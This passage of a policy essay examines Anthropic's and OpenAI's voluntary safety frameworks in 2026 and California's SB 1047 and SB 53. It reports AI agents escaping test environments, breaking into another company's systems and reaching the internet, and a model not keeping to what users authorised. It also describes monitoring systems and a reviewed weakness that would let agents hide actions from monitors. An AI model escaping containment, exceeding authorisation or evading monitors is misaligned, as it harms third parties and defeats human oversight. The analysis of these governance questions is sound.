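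He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses among the Sirens. According to Habryka, some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says the company should never have published it, but he wants people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking it.

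Most of those conversations were private, and only one side has described them, but some of the evidence is in writing. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

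The two statements are compatible. But a person deciding whether to work for Anthropic, or whether to demand a law, wants to know whether the company will stop, and she can learn little about that from a limit the company can change. Anthropic's own public summaries, which are better evidence than anyone's memory, described the policy for more than two years as a commitment not to train or deploy, while the exception was in a footnote.

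Mowshowitz sees a pattern here. Many people had earlier believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they heard that it had never strictly promised not to. He says the company must have known what people believed and did nothing to correct it.

Anthropic seems to have benefited from public ignorance, gaining trust from people who thought the pledge was firmer than it was. Anyone could have read the exception in the footnote, but Downs's voter doesn't read footnotes. Nobody has shown that Anthropic planned this, but the benefit didn't depend on a plan, and the company could have ended the misunderstanding at any time by putting the exception next to the promise.

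### What the new reports add

In place of the pledge, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. The first is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". The goals are "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress. One goal was to launch research projects on unusually strong security. By 2 April Anthropic had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. The original goal was easy to check but also fairly easy to meet, because Anthropic could launch the projects without making anything more secure.

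The second is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which covers one model, it covers all of the company's public models and any internal-only models that could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic has to estimate the overall risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and acknowledge when the risk is high, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Williams and Freund say no other frontier company explains such decisions in a structured way.

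The policy requires outside review of a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, board or trustees decide whether both conditions are met. When version 3.0 came out, Anthropic said none of its models needed a review yet, though it was running trials.

The rules for the reviewers are good. Neither the reviewers nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report, and they can publish their disagreements and any complaints about how the company treated them. But they can't stop a release. Under the policy, Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days and doesn't have to wait for the comments.

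About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. According to the policy, the review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes". The later certification of Responsible Care had the same weakness.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next four and a half months. The changes went in both directions.

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it.
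- Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) required Anthropic to disclose each time it leaves something out of a public report. It also reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

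The July text says that, in situations the appendix doesn't cover, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Nobody could show that the company had broken this promise, because it could always say that it had considered a pause and decided against one.

Version 3.4 also changed what counts as automated research. The threshold is meant to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic now says that AI tools would not cross it by doubling the pace of AI progress if that pace would otherwise have halved, because overall progress would stay the same. The definition is defensible, and Anthropic admits that it has found the threshold hard to pin down. But the same threshold determines when outside review is compulsory and when the promises to delay apply, so changing the definition can postpone both.

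Anthropic can still change the policy easily. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trustees. Anthropic can publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders are not guaranteed any time to object beforehand.

### Does better reporting make up for a weaker promise?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They reason that Anthropic had to keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought a pause was likely. They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

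They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level. These promises would not have let a competitor take the lead, so the argument about competition doesn't explain why they are missing.

The new policy does somewhat better than the old one on two of the four tests. Two strangers could more easily agree on whether Anthropic published a Risk Report within six months than on whether a model had reached ASL-4. Outsiders also learn more, although most of the information still comes from Anthropic. Control over revising the policy has hardly changed.

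A company now faces milder consequences for releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Under the old policy, it had to stop or publicly announce that it was using its escape clause. Either would have been news, and Williams and Freund think a pause could have persuaded others to act. Under the new policy, it can state in a long report that the risk is high but the benefits are higher, and nothing happens unless a reader with some power objects.

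The reports make up for only part of what Anthropic gave up. They are an improvement for researchers and officials, who can compare one report with the next and ask why a safeguard has disappeared. They would be more useful if other developers had to publish the same information, because firms would find it harder to explain away differences from their competitors. But the reports can't replace a promise to stop when stopping is expensive. How much the public has lost depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep that promise, and its readiness to drop it before keeping it required any sacrifice suggests the chance was small.

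The new reporting is also less voluntary than it looks. Williams and Freund note that California and the European Union already expect broadly similar content from large developers.

### After the pledge had gone

Williams and Freund also complained that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. A few months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote about how slowly political institutions react to AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he said that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported were no longer enough. He called for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model. This would be the penalty that falls on both firms in the example, and it is much stricter than anything Anthropic now promises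 to do alone.

That summer Anthropic did pause some of its training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, it said it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

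Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. A few weeks without some of its training environments probably doesn't meet that standard, but it is evidence against the idea that a company will stop work only if it has promised to. The circumstances were easier than those the old pledge was meant for, however. Anthropic was responding to its own accidents, and it was not entirely alone in holding back, because OpenAI paused some of its training in the same summer.

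On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the call to slow down and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

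Embedded evaluators could correct a weakness of the Risk Reports, because someone who works inside a company can see a problem before the company has decided how to describe it. If both companies have them, each also gets better evidence of what the other is doing. In the two-firm example, such evidence changes the outcome only when racing already has some downside, so the evaluators would work best alongside Amodei's second step or a law.

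It has not been confirmed whether evaluators have started work at either company. How useful they are will depend on who chooses and pays them, whether they can publish without permission, and whether the companies must wait for their opinion before a release. INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom achieved little until the regulator stepped in.

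## OpenAI's thresholds and the releases it held back

OpenAI still has a promise much like the one Anthropic removed. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the most dangerous level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached that level. It had already paused part of its training that summer, and later in September it paused more and held back a new model. Anthropic never had to choose between its pledge and its business, so OpenAI's record in 2026 is a better test of whether a company's own standard can restrain it.

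### The two levels, and who decides

The framework dates from December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It originally had four risk levels. In April 2025 OpenAI removed Low and Medium, which it said had played no part in the work, and kept High and Critical. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had been a useful scale for thinking about how dangerous a model was.

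The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tests for three capabilities that could cause it: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. It dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further study.

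A High model makes an existing danger much worse, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model might find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out a new form of attack given only a general goal.

OpenAI may develop a High model under suitable security controls, but it needs strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The rules for High therefore focus on what customers might do with the model. They also require protection against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale, but they are less clear about models still in training or testing, the stage at which OpenAI's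 trouble started in July 2026.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. He can also decide without consulting the group. A committee of the board can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process, and OpenAI doesn't have to notify the public of them. The framework is about as weak as Anthropic's policy on the test of control over revision.

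### The clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced version 2, which allows the company to lower its requirements in response to a competitor's release. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's summary that it "may adjust" them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and reported criticism of the clause.

The full clause is stricter than the summary. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It may then lower its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

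Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 out of 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 40. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60 and still be more protective than its rival. It might argue that the extra risk is small, because a criminal it turns away can use the rival's model instead. But every other careful company could make the same argument, and the public would end up with several lax models instead of one.

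The requirement to confirm the facts should make the clause difficult to use. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that it had to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. Without that knowledge, a company can hardly confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are worse.

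A competitor's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework requires a public announcement when OpenAI invokes the clause, but not for this ordinary part of the assessment. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced its decision on Astra, but outsiders can't tell how much its rivals' models influenced that decision.

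### From High to Critical in seven months

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. It had already said that it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. Critics claimed that the release broke state law. Treating a model as High is weaker than finding that it is High, but it triggers the same safeguards, so a company that isn't sure can take precautions without waiting for proof.

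The next level, Critical, involved much more than extra safeguards at release. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

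The evidence was strong, though it came from OpenAI itself. Experts tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. Astra also got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

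OpenAI could have disputed this evidence to avoid the Critical label. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described full attacks on only two kinds of software. It could also have argued that the attacks were not new enough to meet the other condition. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, which counts in its favour.

Despite the label, OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra's safeguards were good enough, and it began releasing the model on 3 September. It initially reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers, with access for more defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The precautions could therefore inconvenience ordinary customers too.

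In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI's separate filters may catch some of these. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number, so outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% is enough.

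It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed the rule about halting development. Version 2 lists detailed security controls only for High models. When OpenAI published it, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The update doesn't seem to have come in time, because OpenAI was still promising a revision on 18 August. It described Astra's safeguards in blog posts instead. If these posts count as specifying a Critical standard, OpenAI met the requirement before it formally classified Astra as Critical. If the standard had to be in the framework first, OpenAI should have stopped all work on the model.

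### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

| What OpenAI held back | Duration | When the public learned of it | When the public learned it was over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident | 18 August | 18 August |
| The largest planned training run | Until 28 August | 18 August | 1 September |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Late September | 23 October |
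| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI still listed it as held back on 18 November | 28 September | Not over by 18 November |

The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another AI company's systems. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and the early evidence about Astra.

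The framework didn't clearly require this pause. Version 2 requires OpenAI to review safeguards when it finds they aren't working as expected, but not to stop training. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework. The pause also had a practical purpose, since the company had to rebuild the environment its agents had escaped from, so a firm with no safety policy might have paused too.

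Outsiders couldn't verify the pause while it lasted, because OpenAI announced it only afterwards. In August it didn't give exact dates, and in September it said the pause covered "certain" frontier training. The expense of the new monitoring system is easier to quantify. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. This expense is ongoing, but the figure, like the account of the pause, comes from OpenAI.

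The framework better explains the delay to the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra might be Critical, it had reason to demand stronger safeguards during development, as version 2 requires for models it expects to reach that level. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, four days before it called Astra Critical, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. OpenAI itself wrote the new conditions for the restart and decided when it had met them.

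### The September pause is over

A configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The date shows that the pause began before the public heard of the incident. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* also gives 20 September as the date and 11 days as the length of the pause.

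OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For 22 days, anyone who relied on its announcements might have believed the pause was still in force. A rival that wanted to match OpenAI's restraint could have held back three weeks longer than OpenAI did. In the two-firm example from the previous section, matching works only if each firm knows what the other is doing now.

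OpenAI used the pause to let teams of its own agents attack the new defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as admitting that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had found and cut its training systems off from the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents the stronger defences as the reason the company could resume training.

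This pause fits the framework better than the summer pause did. By then OpenAI had a Critical model, so it needed working safeguards during development, and the escape was evidence that one of them had failed. But the framework has no rule about how long a pause must last or who must agree to end it.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore lacked good evidence that OpenAI's defences were adequate when training resumed.

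### The model that didn't come out

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorised it to do. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

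This decision follows more naturally from the framework than any other that year. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as capable as its predecessor, it needed safeguards against its own unauthorised actions before release. The model's own good behaviour is one such safeguard, but the tests suggested that it was unreliable. OpenAI could still have argued that its monitoring would catch any problem, as it partly did for the first Astra, but it apparently decided that monitoring would not be enough.

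Anyone can check that the model isn't on sale, so a withheld release is easier to observe than an internal pause. The reason for it is harder to check. A company might delay a product because it is too expensive to run or not much better than the last one, and cite safety because that sounds better. That is less likely in this case, since the newspaper report described a specific failure in the tests.

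### The rules changed while OpenAI was applying them

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the promised revision of the framework as a rewrite. By 28 September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is under control. The aviation and nuclear industries use them. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

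Parts of the new system were in use by November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. A central system can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These controls cover the training stage, which version 2 had neglected.

OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it is released to the public. Its post of 18 November says only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas version 2 gives the group a role in every release it covers. OpenAI may have meant only that minor decisions don't need the group's review, but outsiders can't be sure which decisions do until it publishes a finished framework.

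The law requires some of these practices, which OpenAI sets out in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as covering situations where its practices go beyond the law. This separation makes it easier to see what the company has added, and it also means that a change to the Preparedness Framework may remove a protection that no law replaces.

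### Did the standard bind the company?

The case that it did rests on the alternatives OpenAI had. It could have disputed the Critical label, or kept quiet in August when it had only a suspicion. It could probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra with extra monitoring. Instead, it delayed its most valuable models while rivals were selling theirs, and it said publicly that its training pause hurt it competitively. A written threshold may have helped by settling in advance that a model with these abilities needed special treatment. Without one, the staff who wanted to slow down would have had to win that argument while the company was competing with rivals.

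The other reading is that management acted case by case, after public embarrassment, and could have chosen otherwise. The summer pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and OpenAI then said that its framework was no longer sufficient. OpenAI itself set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. The chief executive could also have overruled his advisers at each step. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also connects the slowdown with the model's escape.

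Embarrassment doesn't explain everything, though. OpenAI stopped training on 20 September, before the public knew that anything had gone wrong, although it was already under scrutiny and may have expected the news to come out. It may also have stopped to protect its own systems, which a model that can break out of its test environment can damage. That gave the company a reason to stop regardless of the framework or its reputation.

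The second reading seems to fit the training pauses better, at least regarding management's freedom. The framework influenced what OpenAI worried about, but it rarely determined what the company had to stop or when it could start again. The first reading is more convincing for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld after it apparently failed a safety requirement. Even then, the company may have feared another incident more than a breach of its own policy.

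Competition may also have been weaker than usual. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. A company that holds back is less likely to fall behind when a major rival is also slowing down. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 therefore doesn't show what it would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

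The advisory group's dated recommendations would help decide between the two readings. The standard mattered if the group recommended each pause because of a written requirement and management agreed despite commercial objections. It mattered much less if management decided first and asked for a justification later, or overruled the group on other, undisclosed occasions. The lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November, reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, might reveal such records.

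OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators are less likely to do so. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will get access to models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it may be able to tell whether the safeguards work. But the published plans don't give any of the four the task of finding out why management approved a release or ended a pause.

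The eventual release of GPT-6.1 Astra could also show whether OpenAI's standard is binding. If OpenAI publishes the test that the model failed, leaves the passing mark unchanged and lets an outsider confirm the new result, that would be good evidence that it is. If it releases the model under a revised framework with a different test, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the model improved or the requirement became easier. It would be an even better test of the standard if a model crossed a threshold when no agent had recently attacked anyone and a rival was about to release something stronger.

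## California's laws: making companies keep their own standards

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. This power comes from SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care regardless of their own policies.

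### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) in late August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some models built from them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down quickly and a written safety protocol. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, which is almost the same as the test of precision.

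The developer could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure that cause $500 million in damage. From 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report with some redactions. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation.

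Each developer would still have written its own protocol, but a weak one would have given it little protection. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered whether the developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models.

### Did voluntary promises help to stop it?

SB 1047 is a fair test of whether voluntary commitments forestall regulation, because the leading companies made theirs to the White House a year before the bill came to a vote. The bill's opponents cited those commitments. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups asked legislators to vote no and support a national approach instead, "which is why many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments.

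That is the most direct evidence, since the coalition itself linked the promises to the wish to avoid separate state laws. But a trade group wrote it a year after the first companies signed, when that explanation was convenient, so it is weak evidence of why they signed.

On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom on behalf of 14 organisations to ask for a veto. It again cited members' support for the commitments, along with Newsom's and President Biden's executive orders on AI. The groups said they would support "something similar" in California, as an executive order or a bill the following year.

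In its letter to Wiener of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because they affect national security and differing state laws would slow innovation. OpenAI mentioned the voluntary commitments twice. It first dated them correctly, before Biden's executive order, but later wrote that it had "signed on to" the order, which it described as including voluntary commitments. A legislator who remembered only the later passage might have thought that the commitments were part of a government order.

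Other opponents made different arguments. Meta warned that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google said it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI (Local News Matters, 2024). TechNet, a trade group whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety (The Nation, 2024).

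In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention the companies' commitments. He objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and to risk studies by his own agencies. He also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that the consequences for bad actors must be enforceable, which does little to support relying on promises.

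So there is good evidence that opponents used voluntary standards to argue against the bill, but weak evidence that this argument defeated it. In the economists' model of forestalling, a voluntary standard works by keeping the public from starting a political fight. Here the fight took place, and the legislature passed the bill even though the commitments had been public for over a year. Newsom may have had reasons he didn't write down, and the commitments may have made it easier to believe that Washington was handling the matter. But the warnings about California's economy alone could have led him to the same decision.

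Wiener used the same promises to argue for the bill. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he called it a "commonsense measure" to codify what large AI companies had already committed to. This was only partly true, since the companies had never promised the White House that they would undergo yearly audits or accepted penalties. His argument still fits the finding that a voluntary standard can weaken support for a stricter law but help to pass one that makes the standard compulsory. A year later, California passed a law of the second kind.

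### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. The legislature justified the law partly by finding that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public.

Legislators had already weakened the bill to meet objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final text, describes a "very light-touch approach". By then, legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended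 it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the latest changes.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum level of safety | Reasonable care | None beyond the developer's own framework |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
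| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The main duties in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies that train such models have fewer duties.

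A large developer must write, publish, implement and "comply with" a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

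The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so it can set its thresholds as high as it likes. It can also materially change the framework before telling the public, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

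SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments for a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. Under this rule, Google could not have waited 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a model card. SB 53 also defines "deploy", which the Seoul commitments did not. Making a model available to a third party counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might use that exception to call a public launch an experiment, but it would have trouble persuading a court that it released a model to hundreds of millions of users mainly to evaluate it.

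Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The rule makes some ways of exploiting public ignorance illegal. But a company may still publish a weak framework and describe it accurately, and the rule doesn't help readers who find the description too long.

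Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will give the governor and the legislature an anonymized annual summary, so voters may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

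The whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not retaliate against one of them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees are probably the best source of evidence for the attorney general, who otherwise depends largely on what the company writes about itself. SB 1047 would have protected contractors too, but legislators removed that protection from SB 53.

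### A fine of at most $1 million

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The section provides only for fines, so it does not let the attorney general take a model off the market in the way that the US nuclear regulator can close a reactor.

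The maximum fine of $1 million equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with annual revenue of $500 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, it equals about 26 minutes. The larger company takes in roughly $55 million a day, so if holding back a new model reduced its sales by 2%, a day's delay would cost it slightly more than the maximum fine.

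SB 1047 would have allowed larger fines. For a first violation that caused harm, the developer of the cheapest model it covered could have faced a fine of $10 million, and the developer of a model that cost $1 billion to train could have faced one of $100 million.

The attorney general might find several violations in one case. If a court counted each day of a month-long breach as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be about $30 million, still only 0.15% of the larger company's annual revenue. The other consequences of a lawsuit probably deter a large company more than the fine does. A lawsuit can make internal records public, and a victim of a later accident could use a proven breach as evidence of carelessness.

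### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An accusation under the new law came within weeks, over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI did apply some of the safeguards that its framework requires for a High model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These measures protect against misuse by customers.

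The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI didn't appear to have put another kind of safeguard in place before the release. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires protection against the model's own misconduct, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

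Midas and OpenAI disagree about when the framework requires it. Midas says a High rating in cybersecurity is enough. OpenAI says the rating must occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI gave this explanation in the system card it published with the model, and conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

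OpenAI and Midas also disagree about the model's autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI has no definitive way to measure such autonomy, and Midas pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI assumed the worse case on hacking ability, for which it had some safeguards ready, but the better case on autonomy, where the worse case would have required more safeguards.

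None of this proves a violation. If a court accepts OpenAI's reading and its judgement of the model, the company followed its framework. If it accepts Midas's reading, the good-faith exemption might excuse OpenAI's statement that it had complied, but it doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53's duty to comply comes with no such rule, so a company may benefit from its own unclear drafting.

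Midas argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule before the release. That seems right even if OpenAI's reading is correct, because outsiders can't apply a rule before a release if the company explains it only on launch day. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack, so the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is still only an allegation. The hack had led to a similar argument in July. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical in cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework put the model in that category too. SB 53 lets someone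 outside the company enforce the framework, but the company still writes the definitions and runs the tests.

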